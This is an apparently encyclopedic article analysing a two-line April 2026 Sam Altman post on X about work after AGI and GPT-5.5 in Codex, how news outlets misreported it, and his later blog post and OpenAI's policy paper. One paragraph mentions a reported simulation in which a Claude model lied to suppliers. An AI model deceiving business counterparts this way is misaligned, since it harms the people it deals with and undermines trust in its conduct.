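# Sam Altman's X post of April 2026 on work and the economy after AGI

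## What Altman posted on 26 April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, posted two sentences on the social network X, each in quotation marks. The first is a prediction that nobody will work and the economy will collapse after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In the second, an unnamed speaker is giving up long nights of sleep because OpenAI's newest model is too good to stop using. Several news outlets reported the first sentence as Altman's own forecast, while other readers took the pair as a joke about such forecasts.

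### Text, date and reach

Altman's (2026) post consists of two lines, each in its own quotation marks, with no speaker's name, comment or link. In the first, the speaker claims that "post-AGI, no one is going to work" and "the economy is going ...". In the second, the speaker is "switching to polyphasic sleep", which means sleeping in several short periods over 24 hours instead of one long one, because "GPT-5.5 in codex is so good" that the speaker cannot "be sleeping for such long stretches and miss out on working". A Times of India article, copied in Wombatech's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is literally losing sleep over the technology*, introduced the second line as "another statement", which hides the fact that Altman posted the two together.

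Altman posted at 15:37 UTC, which was 8:37 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. The post's ID confirms the time, because X builds IDs from a running count of milliseconds, and this one decodes to 15:37:00 UTC on 26 April. Some reports give other dates. AI Coachella Valley's *Altman Warns AGI Could Collapse the Economy* (2026) put the post on 25 April, which is wrong in every time zone. A date of 27 April is correct only in places such as Tokyo and Sydney, where midnight had already passed. Altman also published a new statement of OpenAI's principles that Sunday, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

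The post had 706,000 views when an aggregator saved a copy at 23:25 UTC, not quite eight hours after publication. A post from the day before, which read only "(and we will fix the former)" (Altman, 2026), had 308,500 views in a copy saved the same minute, after more than 25 hours. A fairer comparison is a joke about GPT-5.5 that Altman (2026) posted on 23 April, which got 265,000 views in about three hours, close to the same hourly rate. So the X post did well in its first hours, though not unusually well for him. X counts each display of a post as a view, so the post had fewer readers than views.

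### Altman, AGI and Codex

Altman, born in Chicago in 1985, left Stanford University after two years and co-founded Loopt, a phone location-sharing network. He has led OpenAI since 2019, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*. The company is best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users at the time of the post. Altman is therefore writing about the economic effects of technology he sells, and he knows more than most people about what his company is building.

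OpenAI exists to build AGI, which its 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used a looser wording, describing AGI on its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". News reports of the X post used a less demanding definition. The Pakistani news site ProPakistani described AGI as AI that can do a broad range of tasks at or beyond the human level.

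The meaning of the first line depends on how AGI is defined. A system that merely equals people at many tasks could leave them plenty of work, if only because the system costs money to run. OpenAI's Charter sets a higher bar, under which machines must outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. Because "most" is not all, the claim that *no one* will work needs a separate argument, as does the claim that the economy will collapse. The post contains neither argument.

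The second line mentions Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user describes a programming task, and Codex reads the existing code, writes changes, runs tests and returns the result with little supervision. The user can then assign another task, so sleeping can feel like leaving the agent idle. The second line expresses that feeling, whoever the speaker is.

Use of Codex was growing fast in the weeks before the post. On 21 April, OpenAI reported in *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026) that Codex had more than 4 million weekly users, up from more than 3 million two weeks earlier. It said the airline Virgin Atlantic was using Codex to test more of its software, and the Japanese company Rakuten was using it to respond to technical incidents. Some teams had also begun to use Codex for work outside programming, such as writing briefs and plans from scattered information.

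### The release of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on Thursday 23 April, three days before the X post. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, noted that GPT-5.4 had come out only six weeks earlier and took the pace as a sign of how hard AI companies were competing for business customers. Paying subscribers got the model first, in ChatGPT and Codex, and developers who build on OpenAI's models got it a day later.

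In the second line, the speaker uses "GPT-5.5 in codex" to praise OpenAI's general model as it works inside the coding agent. OpenAI once made separate models for programming, but it merged them with its general models in GPT-5.4, as Romain Huet of OpenAI explained in a remark that Willison (2026) reproduced on 25 April.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) described a model that can take a "messy, multi-part task", plan, use tools, check its own work and keep going. The strongest claims were about programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, against 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. On an internal OpenAI test whose tasks would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real problems from public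 software projects, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, less than a point above GPT-5.4 and behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%.

GPT-5.5's published score on GDPval is also relevant to the first line. GDPval is a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, in which graders compare a model's output with a professional's. GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons. This does not show that it meets the Charter's definition of AGI, although the result sounds close, because GDPval's tasks are well specified and come one at a time, while a job also includes finding out what needs doing. OpenAI did not present GPT-5.5 as AGI.

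Early users praised GPT-5.5 in much the same tone as the second line. An engineer at the chip maker NVIDIA compared losing access to it to having a limb amputated, and OpenAI printed the remark on the release page. The Decoder (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first overall by a slim margin but found a marked tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Later models have overtaken GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra is available in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

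### Quoting a sentence and asserting it

To assert a sentence is to put it forward as true. If someone asserts that a bank will fail and it survives, they were wrong, and others may fairly hold the mistake against them. A historian who quotes a false prophecy has not prophesied anything, because quoting a sentence only shows it. In ordinary prose the difference is easy to see, because the writer names the speaker and usually adds some sign of agreement or doubt.

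On X people often leave out both the name and the sign. A common form of joke there puts one bare quotation above another that conflicts with it. Someone might post "nobody goes downtown anymore" and under it "i drove around for forty minutes and couldn't find parking". The poster does not believe that the streets are empty and may not have driven anywhere. The lines are things that people say, or could say, and the reader is supposed to notice the clash. Usually the upper line is a confident general claim, and the lower one describes behaviour that makes the claim look silly.

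The X post has this shape, with the general claim first and the personal conduct second. The claim that "no one is going to work" clashes with the conduct of a person who cannot bear to stop working. If the lines were reversed, the post would read more like a warning about people working day and night on the thing that will ruin them.

Quotation marks do not prove that the words are somebody else's, since Altman had used them for his own thoughts in a joke on 23 April. The company Andon Labs had reported that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, and that it won cleanly while the Claude model lied to suppliers. Altman shared the news with the words "don't retweet this", repeated three times inside quotation marks, and added outside them that life imitates art. Readers could tell from the added comment how to take the quotation, but the post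 of 26 April has no such comment.

Altman's use of lowercase does not help to identify the speakers. Both lines are in lowercase, apart from the names AGI and GPT-5.5, and he habitually types that way. Fortune (2026) compared this habit with the style of people in their teens and twenties. It suggests that he typed both lines himself, but he might have done so whether he was inventing them, repeating what he had heard or speaking for himself.

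### Four readings of the post

Readers have taken the post as a sincere forecast, mockery of that forecast, promotion for GPT-5.5, or a self-deprecating joke.

If the forecast is sincere, the first line is Altman's own belief and the quotation marks around it are only stylistic. ProPakistani read it this way, writing that Altman had shared a "bold view" of the future. AI Coachella Valley did too, and linked the post to a policy paper in which OpenAI had proposed, among other things, a public wealth fund. This reading has some support, since Altman had written on his blog on 10 April that fear and anxiety about AI are justified. Both lines of the post could also be true, because the first concerns a world with AGI and the second concerns the spring of 2026. A person who expected paid work to end soon might even work through the night for that reason.

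The form of the post is harder to reconcile with a sincere forecast. In January 2025, when rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman denied them plainly and without quotation marks: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", as Fortune (2025) reported. It would be odd for him to announce the collapse of the economy inside quotation marks and then add a remark about naps. One earlier post can't establish a rule, but it does show how he has made a straightforward statement about AGI.

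On the mocking interpretation, the first line gives other people's prediction that work will end, while users of the most capable tools are working more than before. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter published the next day, described Altman as having "mocked the gap" between the prediction and the users who were sleeping less to write more software. The Times of India article moved between two interpretations. It opened by stating that Altman had predicted economic collapse, and a few sentences later it called the two lines "deliberately contradictory" and the first an echo of a popular fear.

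The newsletter's version assumes that the "i" in the second line is a typical user, and such users did exist. Generative AI for Curious People's *Agentphasic sleep* describes Matt Wiese, a developer who rearranged his nights around the usage limits of Claude, Anthropic's competing product. The allowance ran in five-hour windows, so he napped when he had used it up and went back to work when the next window began. The second line may fairly imitate what programmers were saying, but it is a weak argument against the first line. GPT-5.5 still needed people to give it tasks and judge the results, while a prediction about AGI concerns machines that would need much less of this.

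The reasons to read the post as promotion are its timing and wording. Altman named a product that was three days old, called it "so good", and described a customer who cannot stay away from it. TelecomLive's *‘I can’t afford to sleep’* introduced the post by saying that he was eager to advertise the model. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, had given a more general warning a few months earlier. After Altman spoke of feeling sad and useless beside his own company's tools, Fortune (2026) cited Cappelli's advice not to take such statements too much at face value, because executives who make them are also hyping their products. That advice applies to the X post whatever Altman meant by it. An advertisement can be true or false, and serious or joking, so a promotional motive does not show whether the post was a forecast or a parody of one.

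The post is a joke at Altman's own expense only if the "i" is Altman himself. The joke is then that the man building the machine to end all work cannot stop working because of it, an irony that the Times of India writers found "hard to miss". Some evidence supports this reading. His X profile carried the motto "AI is cool i guess" that week, and in his joke of 23 April he had made fun of his own urge to share good news about GPT-5.5. MindStudio's *Sam Altman's Most Honest Tweet* went further and took the second line as a literal report of his habits. MindStudio sells software for building AI agents and had its own reasons to like the story. The article gives no evidence beyond the post that Altman changed how he sleeps. Its summary also wrongly attributes the phrase in the title to Altman; further down, the article credits it to another X user.

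Most of these readings can be true together. Altman could mock a gloomy forecast, laugh at himself and advertise Codex in the same two lines, and his joke of 23 April had already combined self-mockery with good publicity for GPT-5.5. A sincere forecast could also be gallows humour, or promotion, since a product about to end all work must be powerful. But Altman could not present the first line as his belief and also ridicule it as a mistake. He could, more mildly, regard the collapse as a real danger and still find the people who are certain of it funny.

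The wording alone shows little more than that Altman chose two sentences that are in tension, ended on the one that praises his product, and did not give his own view. A reporter could accurately write that he posted or quoted the first line, but "predicted", "warned" or "denied" would add an assertion that is not in the text. Given the conventions of X, the most natural interpretation is mockery that probably includes some self-mockery and certainly benefits OpenAI. That interpretation relies on how people usually use this form of joke, and Altman may have used it differently.

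Altman is not known to have explained the two lines in a reply or later post. The nearest thing to an explanation came on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, though he did not refer to the post. He said that after superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, people would be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be", as Tangermann reported in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to ...* (2026). If he already held that opinion in April, he would have had good reason to make fun of the first line, but the podcast is evidence only of what he thought in July.

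## How news outlets in several countries reported the post

Reporters who covered the X post had to decide whose words the two lines were, and nearly all attributed both to Altman. Reports from India, Pakistan and the United States described him as an executive who expects the economy to collapse and who sleeps in short naps so that he can keep working until then. A few commentators noticed that the lines conflict, though most of them still believed the part about sleep.

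### The first line as Altman's forecast

The Times of India, one of the country's largest English-language newspapers, described AGI in its headline as technology "that he says will 'collapse' the economy", according to Wombatech's copy. In the opening paragraph, it added that Altman predicted this collapse for a world "hit by mass unemployment". The post does not mention unemployment. The newspaper chose the grimmer meaning of "no one is going to work", which could also describe people who live comfortably on some other income.

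The commentary further down treats the first line as an echo of a popular fear, which does not fit that opening. The byline is "TOI Tech Desk", a team name, so different people may have written the summary and the commentary. It is also possible that one writer noticed the irony late and left the opening unchanged. The background material is relevant only to the forecast. It covers Altman's 2025 prediction that AGI could arrive by 2030 and the doubts of three other people in the industry about AGI as a goal or a concept. This helps readers judge whether AGI is coming, but not whether Altman thinks it will wreck the economy.

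ProPakistani's *Sam Altman Shares Chilling AGI Prediction* (2026) was more dramatic in its headline than in its text. The Pakistani site introduced the post's first line with the neutral verb "wrote". It said the comments reflected Altman's "long-running belief" that AGI could transform society, and concluded that he expects the long-term impact to be "significant", a far milder claim than collapse. It also embedded the post, including the quotation marks, so readers could check the story against the original. The story's wording is close to that of a report by the Indian technology site Digit, so the two sites probably did not reach their interpretations independently.

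*OpenAI CEO Predicts AI Economic Collapse*, a much longer article on the blog AI Domain News, names The News International, a Pakistani daily, as its source. It says Altman "openly predicted" the collapse and "stated plainly" that no one would work. It also claims that the post contained the phrase "mass employment" and explains that Altman must have meant the opposite. The phrase is not in the post. It may be a garbled form of "mass unemployment", the Times of India's own wording, though it could have entered at any stage. A note at the end discloses that AI tools drafted the article and a human editor reviewed it.

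Two American sites left out the second line. AI Coachella Valley, which writes short briefings for a region of southern California, used "warns" in its headline and treated the warning as a sign of OpenAI's own forecasts. It told readers that job displacement had moved from "speculative to operationally acknowledged by OpenAI leadership". A single sentence in quotation marks cannot support that conclusion. The briefing also relied on an OpenAI policy paper, but OpenAI had published it twenty days before the post, and the site itself made the link between them.

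Dr. Matt Lynch's blog article *The Looming Threat of AGI* presented the first line of the post as Altman's "apprehensions". It also said that he "warns that the societal fabric could fray" as millions lose their work, though Altman posted no such warning. The article offers basic income, retraining and regulation as answers to the concerns it attributes to him, and it does not mention the sleepless programmer.

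### The second line as news about his sleep

Reporters had less reason to doubt the second line, because it is in the first person and describes something a person could easily do. NewsBytes, an Indian news site, reported that Altman sleeps in short naps. The Times of India ended its article with a poll asking readers how they felt about polyphasic sleep "adopted by Altman". Even if the speaker is Altman, "i am switching" describes a plan or a change in progress, so it does not show that he had already adopted this sleep pattern.

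An article that TelecomLive reposted covered only the sleep line. Its headline quoted Altman as saying "I can't afford to sleep". In the post, the speaker cannot afford "to be sleeping for such long stretches", which is a complaint about sleeping for too long at a time, not about sleeping at all. The text below the headline was more careful in one respect, reporting that he "wants to switch". But the article left out the post's first line, and without that line for comparison, readers had no reason to suspect a joke.

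The newsletter Generative AI for Curious People printed both lines almost exactly as Altman typed them, including the lowercase, but ran them together as one statement by him. It then turned to developers who had described their own lost sleep, including Wes McKinney, who created the widely used data analysis tool pandas. This makes Altman look like another developer with the same habit, although, unlike them, he posted an unattributed quotation.

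MindStudio described the structure of the post more clearly than most newspapers did, writing that Altman had posted "two quotes side by side" and that he "didn't editorialize". But its article is inconsistent about what he did about sleep. The summary under the headline says Altman reported that "someone" had switched sleep schedules. The body says he is rearranging his own schedule, then that he is only "considering" it, and near the end says again that he is switching. The article also misquotes the line as praising "GPT-5.5 and Codex", which presents a model running inside a product as two separate products.

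MindStudio's argument relies on revealed preference, the economists' idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their words. The company took Altman's line about sleeping less as proof that he values time with his product more than rest. But the line is only his statement, and revealed preference would require a record of when he slept, or at least of when he worked.

MindStudio then disputed the first line, arguing that firms have an "infinite backlog" of projects they would pursue if they could, so AI agents lead people to start more work instead of finishing early. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so that any task a machine takes is a job lost. MindStudio's argument is a serious reply to a careless prediction about today's tools, but it does not settle what happens under AGI. A growing backlog keeps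 people employed only while they remain useful for some part of it, and an AGI might also do the work MindStudio gives as examples, such as planning and checking.

The Innermost Loop was the clearest exception among the early reports. It introduced its remark about Altman's mockery with the sentence "The economy refuses to collapse on cue", so it clearly read the post's first line as mockery. It attributed the sleeping habits to "users" rather than to Altman.

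| Report | Country | Headline or title | Altman's own quotation marks | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of India, in Wombatech's copy | India | "...the technology that he says will 'collapse' the economy" | Lost | Forecast, later an echoed fear | Fact, with irony noted |
| TelecomLive, on sleep | India | "'I can't afford to sleep'..." | Lost | Left out | Fact, or a wish |
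| ProPakistani | Pakistan | "Sam Altman Shares Chilling AGI Prediction: Work May Disappear" | Kept in the embedded post | Forecast | Fact |
| AI Domain News, citing The News International | Not stated | "OpenAI CEO Predicts AI Economic Collapse..." | Lost | Forecast | Fact, with irony noted |
| AI Coachella Valley | United States | "Altman Warns AGI Could Collapse the Economy..." | Lost | Warning | Left out |
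| Dr. Matt Lynch | United States | "The Looming Threat of AGI..." | Lost | Warning | Left out |
| MindStudio | United States | "Sam Altman's Most Honest Tweet..." | Kept, as "two quotes" | One side of a contrast | Fact |
| Generative AI for Curious People | Not stated | "Agentphasic sleep" | Lost | Altman's words | Fact |
| The Innermost Loop | United States | "Welcome to April 27, 2026" | Lost | Other people's prediction | Habit of users |

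### How the quotation became a forecast

The quotation marks were the easiest part of the post to lose. Altman had put them around the lines himself, and they were the only sign that the speaker might not be Altman. But readers take a newspaper's quotation marks to mean that the person named said the words, so a reporter who copied the sentence exactly and put it in one pair of marks, as newspapers normally do, removed that sign. To preserve it, the reporter would have had to put a second pair inside the first or explain that the post was itself a quotation.

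X's page titles for posts make this mistake easier. Each title gives the account holder's name, the words "on X", a colon, and then the post in quotation marks. The title in a saved copy of Altman's post therefore has two opening quotation marks in a row, one from X and one from him. The extra mark looks like a typing error to anyone in a hurry. The copy also omits the line break between the post's two lines.

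The saved copy also contains the earliest dated example of the quotation being turned into an opinion. Less than eight hours after the post was published, traeai.com, the website that made the copy, had added a summary in Chinese, apparently by machine. The summary describes Altman as discussing work and the economy after AGI, and as adjusting his own sleep because of GPT-5.5. A list of "key takeaways" presents the collapse as something that could happen, without attributing the claim to anyone. The full text, with its quotation marks, appears just below.

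The post contains no verb of saying, so each writer had to choose one, and stronger verbs such as "warns" and "predicts" tended to appear in headlines. AI Coachella Valley used "posted" in its text but "warns" in its headline, and ProPakistani used the neutral "wrote" under a headline containing the word "Prediction". Many people read only the headline, so they saw the claim in its strongest form.

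The Times of India kept both lines but presented them as separate statements. Other sites dropped one of them. Omitting a line was more misleading than removing the quotation marks, because a reader who sees both lines can still notice that they clash. On its own, the first line looks like a warning and the second like a lifestyle story.

TelecomLive also reposted the Times of India article, but its copy stops after the sleep quotation and links to the rest. In the next paragraph of the original, the newspaper calls the lines contradictory, so readers who did not click the link saw the prediction without that qualification. The omission need not reflect a misunderstanding at TelecomLive, since short reposts normally keep the top of an article, which in this case contained the error.

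Dr. Matt Lynch's blog seems to be based on the same story. It lists the improvements in GPT-5.5 (reasoning, coding, scientific research, speed, efficiency and safety) in the same order as the Times of India, and it repeats the phrase "mass unemployment". The similarity between AI Domain News and ProPakistani is weaker evidence of copying. Both describe the model as OpenAI's "smartest and most intuitive", but they attribute those words to the company and could have taken them from its announcement.

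Once writers treated the line as a forecast, they drew conclusions from it. AI Domain News called it a "near-term projection" from someone with "deep visibility" into the technology, although the post makes no firm prediction and gives no date for AGI. The outlet's confidence comes from Altman's job, not from the line itself.

The ironic interpretation changed in much the same way as it spread. The newsletter The Innermost Loop used the word "mocked", which became "openly mocks" in a summary on another website. Like "openly predicted", that phrase does not describe the text of the post. The summary also says Altman makes his case by "pointing at users" who sleep less to write more software, which is a fuller argument than the post contains.

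The literal reports could also affect how people understood Altman's later remarks. In July 2026, he said on a podcast that people would be busier than expected after superintelligence, and Tangermann cited this as an example of technology leaders changing their story about leisure. That criticism has a basis, since the industry had earlier promised shorter hours. But anyone who knew the April post only from headlines would have thought that Altman had forecast the end of all work and then reversed himself within three months.

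### The case for the literal reports

Reporters had reasons to take the first line seriously. People normally use their own accounts to say what they think, and Altman gave no name, link or comment to suggest otherwise. There were none of the usual signs of a joke, such as a laughing emoji or a reply that gives it away. Reporters who rarely use X might never have seen the kind of joke in which one anonymous quotation undercuts another. Even readers who know the form well have to infer the joke from two pairs of quotation marks and the order of the lines.

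The first line also sounded like ordinary news, because AI executives had been saying similarly alarming things in earnest. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Altman had said current jobs would "get disrupted" and that "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, had just predicted that white-collar work would be fully automated within a year to 18 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

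The public interest is also an argument for reporting the post as a warning. If the head of OpenAI sincerely expected his product to destroy the economy, people would need to know, and a newspaper that dismissed his statement as a joke would have failed them badly. Reporting a joke as a warning does less harm, at least when readers can see the original post.

These arguments justify covering the post and make the mistake easy to understand, but they do not justify the word "predicted". Altman's February remarks were about the disruption of existing jobs, which can happen in a growing economy, and Fortune reported no forecast from him that the economy would collapse. A reporter who suspected that he was sincere could have quoted both lines and said that he had not explained either, which would have taken one extra sentence. The public-interest argument also counts against the sites that left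 out the second line, because they withheld the best evidence readers had for deciding whether to be alarmed.

### How far the sample reaches

The Times of India is the only large newspaper whose text this comparison includes. The News International's account is included only as reported by AI Domain News, so it is impossible to tell which of them chose the words "openly predicted". The other sources are trade sites, newsletters, company blogs and copies. The sample includes no story from an international news agency or a large European or US newspaper. Such outlets may not have covered the two-line post, or search engines may have ranked the many copies above their stories.

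Searches in Spanish, German and Chinese found no news stories about the post, only a Chinese summary on traeai.com. This is weak evidence about coverage outside English, because much discussion in Chinese takes place on platforms that web searches cover poorly, and a Spanish or German reporter may have translated the line in words the searches missed.

The search method probably favours the literal version too. Searching for the words of the first line finds articles that quote it, and a writer reporting a prediction has more reason to quote it in full than one passing on a joke. People who laughed at the post and moved on left nothing for a search to find. Several rows in the table are also related, so they do not represent separate judgements. The number of rows therefore does not show that most people believed Altman was forecasting a collapse.

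There is little evidence of how readers understood the post. People who saw it on X saw the quotation marks and both lines, which people who came across it through a headline did not, and nobody has published figures for how many people were in the second group. Two sceptical commenters under the ProPakistani article objected to Altman without asking whether he had meant the line. One joked that he had not replaced himself with AI, and the other refused to trust a chief executive after "numerous lawsuits". The Times of India ran a poll asking readers how they felt about his new sleeping habit, but the question assumed that he had one, so the results don't show whether readers thought he meant the line.

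## The blog post of 10 April and OpenAI's policy paper

On 10 April 2026, sixteen days before the X post, Altman published a blog post that discussed people's fear of AI at some length and in his own name. He published it hours after a firebomb attack on his home in San Francisco. On 6 April, OpenAI had released a policy paper on how governments should prepare for AI far more capable than people. Both texts are serious, so they are better evidence of what Altman and OpenAI expected AI to do to the economy than two unattributed quotations are.

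### The attack and the New Yorker article

At 3:45 in the morning a Molotov cocktail hit Altman's house, bounced off and injured nobody, according to a summary of his account in ai-blogpost.vercel.app's *Sam Altman Responds to Molotov Attack, Reaffirms AI Vision Amidst Rising Tensions* (2026). The criminal complaint alleges that a 20-year-old man threw it, drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. The suspect had recently written about fears that AI would "lead to human extinction", according to a San Francisco Chronicle report cited in Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026). He had also posted about 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of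 the messages explicitly called for violence, Fortune (2026) reported. Extinction is a different fear from the loss of work and income discussed in the X post.

Four days before the attack, The New Yorker published an 18,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, with a headline about whether he could be trusted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, summarised it in *OpenAI #16*. The reporters described many alleged deceptions, each of which might look minor by itself, but found no single damning document. Altman disputed or did not remember several of the episodes. Four people who had worked on or closely with one of OpenAI's safety teams said the team received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, after OpenAI had publicly promised 20%.

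Altman called the article "incendiary" in the blog post and suggested that it might have helped to cause the attack, as Robert Wright noted in the NonZero Newsletter. Altman recalled brushing aside a warning that such an article was dangerous at a time of great anxiety about AI. Awake in the middle of the night, he now thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". The link was a guess, and the suspect had reportedly written about extinction, while the article was mainly about Altman's honesty.

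### What Altman argued

Altman put a photograph of his husband and their young child in the blog post, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He then made a case for AI before turning to its dangers. According to ai-blogpost.vercel.app's summary, he described AI as an unmatched tool for expanding what people can do, said demand for it would be almost unlimited, and considered it a moral duty to work towards prosperity for everyone.

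Altman called the fear justified because of the scale of what is happening, which he described as "the largest change to society in a long time, and perhaps ever". A change that large can give people good reason to be afraid, and to demand safeguards, even if it will probably turn out well. Altman could therefore consistently hold that the fear was reasonable and that the future would be good.

Altman argued that AI safety requires more than alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. He wanted a "society-wide response" to new threats, and he included economic policy in it. Fortune (2026) highlighted his call for new policy to help people through a "difficult economic transition", which he expected to lead to a better future.

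Altman also wrote that a few AI laboratories should not make the most consequential decisions about the future by themselves. He wanted individuals to have powerful AI of their own and the public to decide the new rules together. "It is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies", he wrote, while admitting that this process would be "messy and slower than we'd like". He expected that some of his beliefs would prove wrong and that everyone would have to change their minds quickly as the technology developed.

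In the post, Altman said he was proud of having resisted Elon Musk's attempts to control OpenAI, but regretted avoiding conflict and mishandling a dispute with the company's previous board. He ended by welcoming "good-faith criticism and debate" and asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". His hope for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally" was a dark joke in an otherwise earnest post, since someone had tried to burn down his house that morning.

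"Rhetoric" in his request could mean either alarming claims about AI or hostility towards the people who build it. Altman's critics mostly took it to mean the alarming claims.

### Newton's objection and a reply

Newton argued that AI executives had raised the alarm themselves. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI with the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs. Newton saw some of the same language in the blog post, which asked for calm.

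Newton asked why people shouldn't be frightened, so long as they stay peaceful, if the danger is as great as Altman once wrote. He cited a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly, and a Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. He thought people had come to believe what the companies kept telling them. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, though he included its chief executive among those who had spread alarm.

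Others had made similar complaints. A month before the attack, an article in Fortune (2026) blamed Altman and his fellow executives for the public's coolness towards AI, because they had oversold the technology while making people worry about their livelihoods. Om Malik, writing on om.co (2026), thought the companies also had a commercial motive, because talk of enormous stakes helped them win computing contracts, meetings with governments and gentle treatment from regulators.

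Altman has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz distinguished warnings about danger from inflammatory language. He thought that anyone who believes superhuman AI would kill everyone should say so, since that is a claim about cause and effect. He also wanted people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", because he thought such language carried more risk than benefit. Altman's warnings of 2015 and 2023 describe a danger without accusing anybody. If he was asking for less hatred, he could do so without withdrawing those warnings, and his sentence calling the fear justified suggests that he did not want to. Newton himself granted that the executives had been honest about new risks, and pointed to Mythos, a new Anthropic model that could find unknown security flaws in decades-old software.

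The answer is weaker for The New Yorker's article. Investigating the honesty of a powerful executive is ordinary journalism, and the reporters were not calling for anyone to harm him. Mowshowitz's essay cites a commentator who refused to blame the attack on safety campaigners or on journalists who had criticised Altman. By that standard, Altman was wrong to connect the article with the attack. He was writing after a frightening night, though, and Newton said he was tempted to leave the matter there for that reason.

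A distinction between kinds of language also doesn't answer Newton's complaint about OpenAI's lobbying. Altman had asked people to trust the democratic process, but the company had lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety standards that the governor vetoed, and had pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Newton accepted that lobbying is part of democracy, but he objected that OpenAI was using it to limit its own accountability, which made the call for calm "ring hollow". This is the strongest part of his column, because a softer tone from everyone would not solve that problem.

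### The policy paper of 6 April

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) on the same day as the New Yorker investigation. The company's global affairs team wrote the 13-page paper, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI researchers suggested many of the proposals. Of its 20 ideas, which are listed in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, 11 concern the economy and nine concern safety and the control of AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". That is a higher bar than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, so the paper covers a world at least as different from today's as the one in the X post.

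The best-known proposal is a public wealth fund, an investment fund the state would hold for all citizens. It could buy a broad range of long-term assets and pay some of the returns directly to people, including those who own no shares. Someone who lost wages to AI would then receive a small part of the profits from it. OpenAI did not propose a size or a source of money for the fund, and left governments and AI companies to work out how "to seed the Fund". Norway and Alaska had oil revenue to pay into their funds. Mowshowitz objected that a country with a large debt should not start an investment fund, since it can tax the gains from AI whenever it needs the money.

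The tax proposal addresses a weakness in how the United States funds its welfare programmes. Social Security, the public pension system, depends mainly on taxes on wages. When a company replaces an employee with software, the wage and the tax on it disappear, and part of the saving becomes profit, which the government taxes in other ways. OpenAI therefore suggested taxing capital more heavily, through large capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI. It also raised the possibility of "taxes related to automated labor" and of incentives for firms that keep and retrain their workers. In a conversation reported by SecurityBrief Asia, Altman similarly said he suspected that taxes would have to change once AI did most of today's intellectual work.

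Mowshowitz thought this remedy addressed the wrong problem. The state taxes human labour heavily and does not tax the machine labour that competes with it, so firms have an incentive to automate even where a person would do the job as cheaply. A tax on profits would not remove that incentive. He preferred lower taxes on income and asked why OpenAI had not considered taxing consumption.

OpenAI also wanted governments to encourage employers and unions to try a four-day, 32-hour week "with no loss in pay", as NDTV quoted from the paper. The trials would keep output and service at the same level. Someone who now works 40 hours would do the same work in a fifth less time, so output per hour would have to rise by 25%. If a trial succeeded, the firm could make the shorter week permanent or let staff save up the hours as paid leave. The plan would not help people whose employers no longer need them.

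Other proposals do concern people who lose their jobs. OpenAI suggested support that would start automatically when disruption passed a set threshold. This could be cash, training or wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by having to take a lower-paid job. OpenAI also wanted health care and pensions to follow people from one employer to the next, and hoped some displaced workers would move into care, education and community services. Mowshowitz liked the automatic support best, but doubted that it could be temporary, as OpenAI intended, if the disruption kept growing.

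### What the paper assumes about lost jobs

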